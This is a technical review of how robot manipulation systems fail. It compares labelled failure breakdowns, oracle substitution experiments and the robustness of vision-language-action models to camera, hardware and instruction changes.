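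Highlighting the right object rules out one kind of referent error, but the VLA still has to judge where to put the gripper. The 86.9% may therefore include precision errors as well as bad movements. In one set of simulated trials, the robot moved the user's pen holder at least once in 89.2% of attempts but completed the task in 60.3%, so most of the failures came after it had reached the right object. The paper does not separate a slightly misplaced gripper from a poor grip or a badly timed lift.

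Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, found a similar pattern with OBEYED-VLA, a system in which a VLM selects the target and the software hides everything else from the VLA. Their real robot failed more often because it grasped the correctly selected object poorly than because the selection was wrong. In one case of wrong selection, a mayonnaise bottle stood in front of the mustard bottle the robot had to pick up, and the software merged the two into one region. The gripper then hit the mustard bottle. The wrist camera's view was correct, but the system could not give it more weight than the faulty view from the base.

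*FIT-MAC* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives one example of each type from simulation. Told to pick up the bowl next to the cookie box, the VLM chose the bowl next to a ramekin, and the robot grasped that wrong bowl without difficulty. In another trial, the VLM chose the right bowl, but the gripper repeatedly failed to grasp it. Neither this paper nor the one on OBEYED-VLA counts how often each type occurred, so the examples show only that both still occur in systems designed to prevent them.

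### The breakdowns side by side

The next table covers the studies that treat localisation as a separate category. For Lee and colleagues, the table includes disagreements between cameras as localisation errors, because at least one camera's highlight must be on the wrong object. The last column is the share of failures multiplied by the failure rate.

| Study | Robot and tasks | Failures | Method of labelling | Localisation errors, share of failures | Localisation errors, share of trials |
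|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Real arm, rearranging objects | 55 of 173 trials | Traced to one module | 11% | 3.5% |
| Shi and colleagues | Two real arms, nine kitchen skills | 87 of 300 trials | By hand, from module outputs | 24% | 7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Real two-armed robot, four household tasks, plus simulation | 180 labelled | By hand, earliest error | 9%, or 15% with misunderstood language | – |
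| *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Robust Multi-Robot Manipulation* | Several robots working together | 48 | By module | Largest category | – |
| Lee and colleagues, simulated Google Robot | One camera, picking and moving | 37.6% of trials | Right or wrong object highlighted | 13% | 5% |
| Lee and colleagues, simulated WidowX | One camera, picking and placing | 16.6% of trials | Right or wrong object highlighted | 21% | 4% |
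| Lee and colleagues, simulated Franka | Three cameras, selecting an object | 38.4% of trials | Agreement between camera views | 59% | 23% |
| Lee and colleagues, real SO-101 | Three cameras, selecting, picking and placing | 31.9% of 160 trials | Agreement between camera views | 51% | 16% |

In the two simulated one-camera tests, localisation errors account for a larger share of failures with the WidowX (21%) than with the Google Robot (13%), but they cause failure in a slightly smaller share of the WidowX's trials (last column).

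### Why the percentages are hard to compare

Different teams put the same event in different categories. If the robot's software selects the right mug but the arm moves towards the sugar bowl, FIT-MAC's monitoring software records an execution failure, because the selected target was correct. Zhang and colleagues' scheme would classify the same movement as a failure to follow the instruction. Their scheme also mixes symptoms with causes. If a model misjudges the position of a sponge and the gripper closes beside it, an annotator could reasonably choose either grasp misalignment or perception misalignment.

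Annotators who attribute each failure to the earliest error still have to decide what counts as an error. *NovaPlan* assigns a failed action to the first stage whose output the next stage cannot reliably use. If depth estimation distorts the scene and tracking then fails, the failure is assigned to depth estimation. An output that is slightly wrong but still usable is not counted as the cause, even if it contributes to the failure later.

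Small errors often act together. If the model's point for the mug is 6 mm too far to the right and the calibration adds another 6 mm in the same direction, the total exceeds the gripper's 10 mm clearance and a finger comes down on the rim. Neither error alone would have caused the failure. Someone who gives each trial a single label has to choose one of these errors or, more likely, the grasp, since that is where the failure becomes visible. Oracle experiments, which replace one component's output with the correct answer, would show that correcting either error prevents the failure.

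Perception's share of failures also depends on how often the other stages fail. *Simple-to-Complex Structured Demonstrations for Vision-Language-Action Learning* (2026) states that its percentages describe the mix of observed failures, not the probability of failure in a trial. Suppose localisation fails in 10% of trials, grasping fails in 20% of the trials that get that far, and the later motion fails in 20% of the rest. Out of 100 trials, about 42 fail, and localisation accounts for 24% of those failures. If better hardware and control reduce the other two failure rates to 5% each, only about 19 trials fail, and localisation accounts for 53% of those failures even though it still fails in 10% of trials.

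The share of failures traced to perception can also fall without any improvement in perception. Vo and colleagues varied how many movements their robot made before taking new images. In a scene with one target and four other objects, it completed 85% of trials with 10 movements and 56% with 20, although the system still found the right object in most trials at both settings. Failures nearly tripled because the robot reacted more slowly, so the share caused by choosing the wrong object would have fallen sharply.

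Even the meaning of a percentage can be unclear. In one analysis, *UniManip* describes failed grasps as 16% of all trials but motion errors as 10% of failures. If one third of trials failed, 10% of all trials would be three times as many cases as 10% of failures.

### What range do the figures support?

Clear localisation mistakes, meaning the wrong object or a badly placed point or box, account for about 10% to 25% of failures in most of the results, including those from TiPToP, ZeroMimic and the one-camera tests by Lee and colleagues. The share in the study by Zhang and colleagues is also in this range if the count includes misunderstood language, and reaches 25% if it includes every failure to follow an instruction. In the three-camera tests, which had look-alikes in every scene, the share was between 50% and 60%. A home with several similar mugs may be closer to those tests than to a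 table of distinct objects.

A broader definition of perception gives higher figures. Counting wrong shape estimates as perception errors raises TiPToP's figure from 11% to 35%. If every AnyGrasp error came from bad depth, ZeroMimic's figure would rise from 24% to 55%. If all the grasp misalignments also began with a wrong position, the figure for Zhang and colleagues would be 57%. The last two figures are upper limits, because some grasps fail for other reasons, such as an object slipping from a correctly placed gripper. The true share in these two studies could be anywhere between the narrow and broad figures.

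TiPToP's trials used an older Gemini model, and *MotorMind* reports that stronger VLMs reduce some types of error. A newer model might therefore cause fewer than the 6 failures the older one caused in 173 trials, but even a perfect model could prevent only those 6 unless it also helped with shapes or grasps.

None of the breakdowns in the table has a category for camera-to-robot calibration, so any failures caused by calibration errors must be counted in other categories, probably as grasp failures. To find them, a developer could measure the object's true position after each failed grasp and compare it with the model's point, the back-projected position, and where the gripper closed. This takes a few minutes per failure and gives the size of each error in millimetres instead of a single label.

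## How much does success rise when localisation is corrected?

Failure labels record where someone thinks a trial went wrong, but not whether the robot would have succeeded without that error. Researchers can test this by changing one component, keeping the rest fixed and repeating the trials. In an oracle substitution, they replace the component's output with the correct answer, usually taken from a simulator, which stores the true position of every object. The rise in the success rate shows how much the component's errors had lowered it in that system.

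### What a substitution measures

In the earlier example, localisation fails in 10% of trials and the two later stages each fail 20% of the time. Perfect localisation would raise success only from 57.6% to 64.0%, because some of the trials it corrects would fail at a later stage. If each later stage failed only 5% of the time, perfect localisation would add 9 percentage points.

The controller (the software that moves the arm) limits how far success can rise, however accurate localisation becomes. A small gain can therefore mean that localisation was already good, or that the controller fails so often that better localisation hardly matters.

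The benefit of correcting one component's error can also depend on the errors in other components. When pointing and calibration were each 6 mm off in the mug example, correcting either one saved the grasp. If each is 12 mm off, correcting only one still leaves the gripper 12 mm off, and the grasp fails. An experiment that corrects only pointing would therefore make pointing seem responsible for the whole failure in the first case and none of it in the second.

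### True masks in simulated homes

*HomeRobot* (Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues, 2023) ran an early test of this type. A mobile robot had to find a small object on a named type of furniture, pick it up, find another type of furniture and put the object there. The masks of the object and furniture came either from Detic, a detector that accepts class names as free text, or from the simulator, which supplied the true masks. The table gives the percentage of episodes that reached each stage.

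| Skills and masks | Found object | Picked it up | Found destination | Placed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, true masks | 66.6 | 61.1 | 50.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned, Detic | 21.7 | 10.2 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| Rule-based, true masks | 54.1 | 48.5 | 31.5 | 5.1 |
| Rule-based, Detic | 28.7 | 15.2 | 5.3 | 0.4 |

Replacing Detic's masks with ground-truth masks raised overall success by 14.4 percentage points with learned skills and by 4.7 points with rule-based ones. The robot almost never succeeded with Detic's masks, but it still failed in 85% of episodes with ground-truth masks and learned skills. In that setup, it found the destination in about half the episodes and placed the object in only 29% of those.

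With true masks, the learned skills found the object more often than the rule-based ones, but with Detic they found it less often. Yenamandra and colleagues had trained the learned skills only on true masks, so the training included no wrong ones. The rule-based robot combined its detections in a map, which the team thinks reduced the effect of detection errors. Some of the 14.4-point gain may therefore reflect the mismatch between the training masks and Detic's.

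The masks affected whether the robot found the right object and got close enough to it. The simulation did not model the gripper, and the robot picked up the object with a single command, so these figures do not measure how precisely a robot must aim.

Real detectors recovered much less of the loss. *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (2024) reports that one team in the 2023 HomeRobot competition performed much worse in every skill when it switched from true masks to Detic. The team then added a detector trained on the competition's objects and furniture. *HomeRobot Open Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation Challenge 2023 Participant Report* (Kuzma, Humennyy and Partsey, 2024) reports a sevenfold improvement, or 2.4 points, which implies a rise from about 0.4% to 2.8%. The team also changed the placing skill and the high-level rules, so better masks account for only part of the improvement.

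### A person in place of the VLM

*Manipulate-Anything* (Duan, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used a person as the oracle. In this system, a VLM draws a box around the part to grasp and chooses the camera view that shows it best, and another network proposes the grasps. On a simulated task with a Jenga tower, a person made both of the VLM's decisions. In a separate test, a person judged whether each step had succeeded, which is also normally the VLM's job.

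The paper presents the effect only as a chart, but a person could have added at most 22.7 points, because the system already succeeded in 77.3% of attempts at this task with the VLM. The person chose both the box and the view, so the test can't isolate the effect of either. The system could also make up to 30 attempts at a step, which would hide many localisation errors that a single attempt would expose.

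*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison in a benchmark for language models that write robot programs. In one setting, the programs receive true masks and object poses from the simulator. In another, they have the same high-level functions, but these estimate the masks and poses from colour and depth images. Average success was higher with the true values. Those values correct depth and orientation as well as position in the image, so the difference reflects all perception errors combined.

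### True coordinates in RoboMME

*RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of giving the model a point in the image. Its 16 simulated tabletop tasks require a robot to remember something it can no longer see, such as which of several identical containers covers the green cube. The researchers trained versions of the VLA π0.5 to follow short subgoals. One version receives only words, such as "pick up the green cube", while another also receives a position in the image, such as [63, 152].

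In the oracle tests, the simulator wrote the subgoals. According to *Gamma* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, the version with coordinates received one sentence before each short series of movements. This sentence contained the current step and, if the step involved an object, that object's current pixel coordinate. The oracle did not supply a depth or a grasp pose. The table gives the average success rate in percent.

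| Source of the subgoals | Words only | Words and coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator (oracle) | 49.6 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained on the tasks | 29.0 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted only | 23.3 | 11.6 |

When the correct subgoals were already given, adding true coordinates raised average success by 34.5 percentage points. Nearly all of the gain came from the eight tasks involving hidden objects or objects singled out earlier, where average success rose from 27% to 94%. In the other eight tasks, which involve counting or copying a movement, it rose only from 72% to 74%.

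Words can't distinguish identical containers, so in the first group the coordinate also identified which object to choose. Most of the 34.5 points must therefore come from preventing the policy from choosing the wrong object. The experiment did not measure how much success would fall if the coordinate were on the right object but a few pixels off.

Wrong coordinates can be worse than none, as adding those from Gemini 2.5 Pro halved the success rate. In a task that only required picking up a cube of a given colour several times, success fell from 63% to 18%. The policy had trained only on true coordinates, so it probably never learned to ignore wrong ones. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model, and Dai and colleagues note that it often misread the simulated images without extra training.

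### GPT-6 Astra against the oracle

*Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?* (Chen, Fang and Liu, November 2026) tested a much stronger VLM, GPT-6 Astra, with the π0.5 policy that accepts coordinates. Astra received the current image and a record of the episode so far, and returned the next subgoal, with a pixel coordinate if the step needed one. After each series of movements, a smaller VLM checked whether the step was finished. Astra answered only 3.63 requests per episode on average.

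With Astra, the robot succeeded in 633 of 800 episodes, or 79.13%. This is 4.95 points below the 84.08% that Dai and colleagues measured with oracle subgoals. On the eight tasks where true coordinates had made a large difference, success was 93.0% with Astra and 94.2% with the oracle. Astra had to remember the right object as well as locate it, so memory and localisation errors together reduced success very little on those tasks.

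The widest gap was in StopCube, a task in which the robot must press a button just as a moving cube reaches a target for, say, the third time. Success was 18% with Astra and 49.7% with the oracle, which accounts for 2 of the 4.95 points. The button stays in one place, so this task depends on counting and timing much more than on pointing. Another 1.1 points came from a task in which the robot swings a cube back and forth a set number of times, where success was 82% with Astra and 100% with the oracle.

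The two systems also differed in how often they updated the subgoal. The oracle sent a new one before every series of movements, while Astra kept each one until the smaller VLM reported that the step was complete. Chen, Fang and Liu have not yet separated the failures into those caused by planning, monitoring and execution. The 4.95 points are therefore an estimate of the combined effect of all the differences, and localisation probably accounts for a small part of it.

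### When the controller is the limit

Even with oracle subgoals, the robot inserted a peg correctly in only 15.6% of episodes, compared with 18% with Astra. Dai and colleagues attribute the low rate to the precise control that insertion requires. They also saw the policy handle the wrong object in cluttered scenes even when the subgoal was unambiguous, so a VLA may not act on a correct coordinate.

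In another experiment, *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) replaced this policy with GPT-6 Astra, which commanded the gripper's movements itself. It succeeded in 92.1% of the 800 episodes overall and 92% of the peg insertions. The 84% reached with oracle subgoals was therefore a limit of the π0.5 policy, or of how it received its instructions, rather than of the tasks.

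*AgentMem* (2026) lists a leaderboard entry that combines an Astra planner with oracle execution, in which the simulator's own software carries out each chosen action. This entry succeeds 99.4% of the time, about 20 points more than the system that combines Astra with π0.5. Replacing Astra's subgoals with the oracle's raises success by about 5 points. These comparisons are rough because the entries differ in more than one component, but they suggest that executing the movements was a much bigger problem than choosing and locating the target.

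Localisation errors also lowered success only slightly in *OA-WAM*, the model that receives object positions repeatedly during a task. It gets its masks from SAM 3 and estimates depth from colour images. In simulation, its success rose from 90.5% to 91.8% with true masks, to 91.9% with exact depth, and to 93.1% with true object poses. The repeated updates, and the camera images the model also receives, may be why depth errors that would ruin an open-loop grasp reduced its success so little.

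Correct positions raise success more when the object moves. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) estimates an object's velocity from images so that the robot can plan for where the object will be. Supplying the true velocity instead raised success from 83.3% to 92.3% with one model and from 78.7% to 90.0% with another. The robot made contact with the object about equally often either way, so the improvement must have come from better contact, presumably because the gripper arrived at the right moment or in a better position.

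Researchers can also replace a component with a different imperfect one. In *VoLo* (2026), a VLM directs a VLA and other tools. The success rate was 41.8% with the default set-up, 36.1% when perception used SAM 3 with points from a VLM, and 17.8% without the VLA. The choice of perception tool therefore mattered less in this test than having the VLA, but the test didn't measure how much perfect perception would add.

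### Adding target positions to a real arm

The true position of an object is seldom available on a real robot, so researchers usually add or improve localisation instead. In *Pointing-VLA*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave π0.5 explicit targets. The targets come from a model based on Embodied-R1, the pointing VLM mentioned earlier, but this model outputs positions directly instead of writing coordinates as text. For the grasp, it produces a heatmap of the part to hold, and software picks the point with the highest value. For the placement, it outputs a single point in the tray. The software converts both points into the robot's coordinates.

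The robot had to pick up a white object by its lower part, stand it upright in a green tray and let go. The researchers ran 150 trials with π0.5 alone and 150 with the added targets, divided equally among three scenes.

| Outcome | π0.5 alone | With added targets |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 79 | 121 |
| Failed before lifting the object | 47 | 16 |
| Lost the object during transfer | 8 | 9 |
| Reached the tray but did not release the object upright | 13 | 4 |
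| Uncertain | 3 | 0 |

Adding the targets raised π0.5's success rate from 52.7% to 80.7%, a gain of 28.0 points (95% confidence interval roughly 18 to 38). Most of the gain came from the grasp, as one would expect if π0.5 had often aimed at the wrong place. The targets made little difference during the transfer, when the robot already held the object. In trials that reached this stage, the robot lost the object about 8% of the time with π0.5 alone and about 7% with the targets.

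The paper reports more failures before the lift (16) than during transfer (9), although it calls transfer the main remaining bottleneck. Some of those 16 may still be localisation errors, because the added targets were themselves predictions. If correct targets prevented every remaining failure at the grasp and the tray, but the robot still lost the object in 7% of trials, success would be about 93%.

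With π0.5 alone, the robot succeeded least often in the scene without a distracting object (20 of 50 attempts) and most often with a red cylinder nearby (33 of 50). A distractor should make the task harder, so something else probably differed between the scenes. The added targets raised success in all three scenes, by 32, 32 and 20 percentage points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to one unusual scene.

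The same paper gives an example of components interacting. In four simulated tasks, Chen, Li and colleagues combined two ways of choosing the grasp point with two ways of choosing the placement point. Each point came either from their own method's output or from an alternative they call Attention. The table gives the average success rate over 96 episodes, in percent.

| Grasp point from | Placement point from Attention | Placement point from the pointing output |
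|---|---|---|
| Attention | 55.2 | 58.3 |
| Heatmap | 36.5 | 72.9 |

Switching the grasp point to the heatmap lowered success by 18.7 points with Attention placement but raised it by 14.6 points with the other placement method. Most of the difference between these results came from one task, stacking cubes, where success fell from 100% to 16.7% with the heatmap and Attention placement. The paper does not explain that drop.

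In another stacking test with cubes of several colours, the heatmap selected the correct cube in all 48 cases, but the robot completed only 43 of them. The other five failures weren't caused by choosing the wrong cube.

### A correct mask that hardly helped

Lin and colleagues, who compared tight and widened masks, also tested the grasp-planning network on the whole scene without any localisation. In that condition the robot grasped the target in 1 of 40 attempts, compared with 8 with the tight mask and 29 with the widened one. Adding the tight mask contributed 17.5 of the 70 percentage points gained, and widening it contributed the other 52.5.

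The first result is less surprising than it looks, because without localisation the network proposed grasps for everything in the scene, and the robot had no way to tell which of the five to eight objects, or which part of one, the person wanted. The experiment therefore shows that the robot needs some localisation, but it does not measure how much the robot would gain from replacing a fairly good mask with a perfect one.

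In a separate test of the full system, Lin and colleagues reported each module's accuracy over 45 instructions. The robot succeeded on 39, and the localisation module's output was wrong on three. Correcting those errors could have added at most three successes, or 6.7 percentage points. Lin and colleagues name overlapping objects that hinder localisation as the primary cause of failure, but by these figures localisation errors contributed to at most half of the six failures.

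### When was localisation the main limit?

Gains in percentage points are hard to compare when systems start from different success rates, so the next table also shows the share of original failures that disappeared, which is the gain divided by the original failure rate.

| Study and change | Success before and after | Gain in points | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yenamandra and colleagues, learned skills: true masks for Detic's | 0.4% → 14.8% | 14.4 | 14% |
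| Dai and colleagues: true coordinates added to true subgoals | 49.6% → 84.1% | 34.5 | 68% |
| Chen, Fang and Liu: oracle subgoals for Astra's | 79.1% → 84.1% | 5.0 | 24% |
| *OA-WAM*: true object poses | 90.5% → 93.1% | 2.6 | 27% |
| *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning*, first model: true velocity | 83.3% → 92.3% | 9.0 | 54% |
| Chen, Li and colleagues: predicted targets added | 52.7% → 80.7% | 28.0 | 59% |
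| Lin and colleagues: tight mask added | 2.5% → 20.0% | 17.5 | 18% |

By this measure, locating the target was the main limit for the robot with the white object, the moving objects and the RoboMME policy that received only words. It was not the main limit for *OA-WAM* or the system with Astra, where supplying the true values removed only about a quarter of the failures. The robots in HomeRobot and LangGrasp needed better localisation to succeed at all, but even with it, most attempts failed at placing the object or planning the grasp.

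The shares above 50% far exceed the 10% to 25% that most labelled breakdowns gave for clear localisation mistakes, partly because the added information did more than correct a misplaced point. It specified which container the RoboMME policy should open, and it gave the real arm an explicit target that π0.5 does not normally produce.

All of the oracle results come from simulation, but a developer can run a rough version of the test on a real robot. In half the trials, chosen at random, a person clicks on the target in the camera image and the software uses that pixel instead of the model's. If the success rate is about the same with and without the clicks, the developer should look for the problem in the depth reading, the calibration, the grasp planner or the controller.

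## Do models that output motion directly avoid these errors?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) avoids calibration errors because it doesn't use a calibration file. Most VLAs also don't use depth readings, which could come from the table behind the mug. But a VLA still has to bring the gripper to the mug, so it must represent the mug's position in some form. It learns to do this from demonstrations, where a person steers the robot through a task while software records the images and movements.

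Suppose every demonstration with the mug used the same camera over the table. Whenever the mug appeared at column 384, row 240, the person moved the gripper to a point 85 mm to the right of the camera's axis. Training adjusts the network until it reproduces these movements. The network never receives the focal length or the camera's position, but both are built into the link it learns between image and movement. *G³VLA* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that VLAs have to infer this geometry from demonstrations even when the robot's developer knows the calibration.

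Learning the link between image and movement has an advantage over explicit calibration. If the arm's reported position is off by 10 mm in the same way during training and in use, the learned movements already allow for the error. But the link holds only for camera positions like those in the training data. If the camera over the table later tips by 5°, the mug moves about 52 pixels in the image, which corresponds to 70 mm on the table. The same tilt would cause errors in a modular pipeline, but a developer could correct them by recalibrating. A VLA has no separate calibration to correct, so the developer has to move the camera back or train the model on new data.

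### When the camera moves

Researchers often test this on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that most recent VLAs complete more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeats the tasks, changing one factor at a time, such as the lighting, the camera's position or the arm's starting pose. The table gives success rates in percent. The first three rows come from that paper, and the rest from 2026 papers that used the same test.

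| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm's starting pose changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 |
| w²VLA | 88.6 | 9.8 | – |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8 | 65.7 | 60.8 |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 |

The two OpenVLA-OFT rows show how much a wrist camera helps. Its view stays the same when someone moves the other camera. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the other camera, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) hides the wrist image in its tests so that the model can't rely on a view that hasn't changed. For a developer whose robot has a wrist camera, the score with both cameras is more useful.

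Newer models still have trouble when the camera is moved. In *RoboSeed* (2026), ABot-M0 succeeds 94.9% of the time under changed lighting but only 65.7% with a moved camera. ΔWAM is a world-action model, which learns to predict what will happen as well as how to move. According to *ΔWAM* (2026), it handles a new starting pose very well but is 14.9 points behind the best competitor when the camera is moved. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that camera position is the only change on which w²VLA fails.

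How far the camera moves strongly affects success rates. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven VLAs in November with 22 kinds of change, each at three strengths. The next table gives the success rates, in percent, for four of the models. The last three columns show the largest rotation and displacement of the camera.

| Model | Unchanged | Light JPEG compression | 5° and 1 cm | 10° and 3 cm | 15° and 5 cm |
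|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 68.5 | 46.0 | 31.5 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 64.5 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 49.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 95.0 | 61.5 | 63.0 | 46.0 | 29.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 70.0 | 58.5 | 43.0 | 29.5 |

Even the smallest camera shift lowers these models' success rates by about 30 points. JPEG compression so light that a person would hardly notice it lowers them nearly as much, and most other mild changes bring them down to a similar level. Something besides the named change probably differs between the runs with a change and those without, although Chen and colleagues don't discuss this. Compared with the runs on compressed images, the smallest shift lowers π0.5's success rate by only 6 points and doesn't lower GR00T N1.7's. The largest shift more than halves the success rate of every model in the table except TBD-VLA.

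A VLA can also receive a wrong position from the arm itself. When Chen and colleagues added random errors to the reported position of the hand, with standard deviations of 5 cm and 15°, π0.5 succeeded in 31.0% of attempts. When they replaced all such readings with zeros, it succeeded in 70.5%, so for this model wrong readings were worse than none. The reverse was true for TBD-VLA, which succeeded in 32.5% of attempts with the wrong readings and 0.5% with zeros.

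### When the hardware changes

*Self-Calibrating Vision-Agent-Action* compared the simulated modular system described earlier with eight VLAs already trained on LIBERO, after varying the arm, gripper, camera position, lens, lighting, table, objects and coordinate frame. Changing the gripper or rotating the coordinate frame lowered the VLAs' success rates most, and several VLAs kept high success rates when neither changed.

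The main comparison covers 18 set-ups, with 20 attempts in each. Every set-up has a new gripper, a rotated frame or both, and some have further changes. The modular system succeeded in 268 of 360 attempts (74%), compared with 76 (21%) for X-VLA, the best VLA overall. The table gives success rates in percent for three of the VLAs and for the modular system before and after refinement.

| Set-up | X-VLA | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | Modular, before | Modular, after |
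|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 95 | 90 | 90 | 70 | 85 |
| Gripper changed | 2 | 35 | 0 | 56 | 71 |
| Frame rotated | 45 | 0 | 0 | 78 | 90 |
| Several changes | 23 | 6 | 0 | 64 | 73 |

All three VLAs did better than the modular system in the set-up they were trained on. They did worse only after the hardware changed, and the researchers chose these 18 set-ups because they include the two changes that had hurt the VLAs most. The modular system's 230 successes before refinement are also a fairer result than its 268 afterwards, because the team already had results from these set-ups when it refined the system.

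In the set-ups with a rotated frame, the image looks the same as before, but a command to move forward sends the hand in another direction. An engineer who knew about the rotation could correct it with one line of code, so these set-ups test installation more than localisation. The gripper set-ups are a better test, and on those the refined system beat the best VLA, GR00T N1.7, by 36 points.

The comparison is also uneven because the modular system had a depth camera and the VLAs had only colour images. In an ablation with 60 attempts in three of the set-ups, replacing the depth camera with a network that estimates depth from a single image cut the modular system's successes from 50 to 20. That loss of 30 was larger than the loss from reusing the old calibration (28) or ignoring lens distortion (18). A good part of the system's lead may therefore come from measured depth.

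Removing other components mattered less. The full system succeeded in 50 attempts. The robot succeeded in 43 without first looking around the workspace, 44 without touching the table to measure its height, and 50 without re-reading the scene as it moved. Chance could explain the first two drops, given how many components the team tested.

The refined system's 92 failures in the 18 set-ups were mostly problems of position:

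| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| Placement still off target after correction | 41 |
| First attempt to pick up the object missed | 27 |
| A later attempt to grasp it again missed | 19 |
| Other | 5 |

Missed grasps made up half of the failures, even though the robot had measured its own camera and hand. Two tasks, picking up a bowl from a drawer and from the top of a box, accounted for 40% of the total. These counts don't show whether the VLM, the depth reading or the gripper caused the failures.

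The system's explicit model of the robot carries over to new hardware only if its assumptions still hold. Its calibration assumes that the fingertips move straight towards each other, but on a Robotiq 2F-85, the gripper in TiPToP, they follow an arc. With that gripper, the system failed in all 20 attempts, while the VLAs succeeded in between 0 and 6.

### Giving a VLA the calibration

Peng and colleagues took a middle course and supplied a VLA with the camera calibration as extra input. For each patch of the image, G³VLA adds an embedding of the direction in which the camera sees it:

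((u − cx)/fx, (v − cy)/fy)

This is the back-projection formula without the depth. For the model's point on the mug, the two numbers are 0.107 and 0. Another component uses the cameras' relative positions and rotations to connect patches from different cameras. The model still outputs motion, so it never needs to predict a single 3D point.

To find out how much the calibration matters, the team supplied wrong values on purpose. The table gives average success on LIBERO, in percent.

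| Calibration supplied | With π0 | With π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the ordinary VLA) | 84.6 | 95.9 |
| Correct | 87.0 | 97.0 |
| Slightly wrong | 86.6 | 96.7 |
| Random during use only | 79.2 | 90.6 |
| Random during training and use | 83.8 | 94.6 |

"Slightly wrong" means errors of up to 1 cm in the camera's position, 1° in its rotation, 2% in focal length and 2 pixels in the image centre. In the mug example, the position and rotation errors alone could add up to 24 mm, more than twice the gripper's clearance on each side. With slightly wrong values, G³VLA lost less than half a percentage point. It lost only 6 to 8 points even with random values during use, whereas an open-loop pipeline with a random calibration would hardly ever reach the object. The model evidently gets most of its information about position from the images and the demonstrations, and uses the calibration only as a hint.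 This makes it tolerant of calibration errors, but also explains why correct values add only one to two and a half points.

Calibration helped more when the camera viewpoint varied. Peng and colleagues rendered each of 500 demonstrations from one of 16 viewpoints, which made the training set more varied but no larger. Ordinary π0 succeeded 86.1% of the time from those viewpoints and 80.6% from eight new ones, while G³VLA succeeded 89.1% and 87.0% of the time. From the hardest viewpoint, far away and almost level with the table, calibration raised success from 68.3% to 78.3%.

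Ordinary π0 lost only 5.5 points in this test, compared with 78 in the one by Fei and colleagues. The two losses are not directly comparable, because the tasks and camera positions differ and both versions had a wrist camera. Still, the difference suggests that a VLA depends on one camera position mainly because its demonstrations contain only one. In tests on real robots after the full training run, each model made 12 attempts to move a test tube, with the camera at new viewpoints. Calibration raised π0.5's successes from 5 to 7 and left π0's at 7, but these attempts are too few to confirm the gain seen in simulation.

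Another approach replaces the vision-language model at the core of the policy with a network designed for 3D reconstruction. X-Era AI built such a policy and reports in *E0.5* (2026) that it succeeds in 88.8% of LIBERO-Plus attempts, averaged over all types of change.

### The right movement for the wrong object

Besides reaching for the wrong place, a VLA can make a referent error. Several experiments show that VLAs often choose a target without using the instruction. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate on LIBERO's object tasks hardly changed. In those tasks, the model can infer which object to pick up from the scene alone.

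In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to request a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, π0.5 went for the object from the original instruction in 86.5% of attempts and for the newly requested one in 13.0%. On a real robot the figures were 80.8% and 10.8%, and for GR00T N1.7 they were 94.2% and 4.2%. A simple classifier could still identify the newly requested object from the models' internal states, so the information was present but rarely determined where the arm went.

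Testing only the original instructions would miss this, because the robot picks up the correct object every time. For *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) therefore built training scenes in which the image alone can't reveal the task. They measure this ambiguity with scene entropy, the average uncertainty about the task given only the scene. A scene with K equally common tasks has an entropy of log₂ K bits. Scene entropy averages 3.78 bits in RoboFollow, equivalent to about 14 equally likely tasks, and 0.88 bits in LIBERO, equivalent to fewer than two.

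RoboFollow also scores intent separately from execution, so a robot that reaches for the right object and drops it still gets credit for its choice. When the instruction identified an object by its position relative to others, π0 scored 98.2% for intent on the arrangements it was trained on. After Guo and colleagues swapped the objects' positions and left the instruction unchanged, its score fell to 0%. Random choices would have been right occasionally, so the model was probably still reaching for where the object had been in training. π0.5's score fell from 99.1% to 45.5%. When the instruction gave the object's colour, size or shape instead, both models still scored 77.5% after the swap.

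Building the VLA on a better VLM did not solve the problem. Guo and colleagues asked 20 questions about the objects in one type of scene. The VLM inside π0.5 answered 3 correctly and Qwen3-VL-4B answered 19. They then built a VLA on Qwen3-VL-4B and trained it on those scenes. After the objects were swapped, its intent score was 6.3%, while π0.5, trained on the same data, scored 75.7%. Recognising an object and moving towards it are evidently separate skills in these models. More varied instructions helped in some tests. With five wordings per task instead of one, π0.5's intent score rose from 41.5% to 53.0% when both the arrangement and the instruction were new, but it hardly changed (31.6% and 32.0%) when only the instruction was new.

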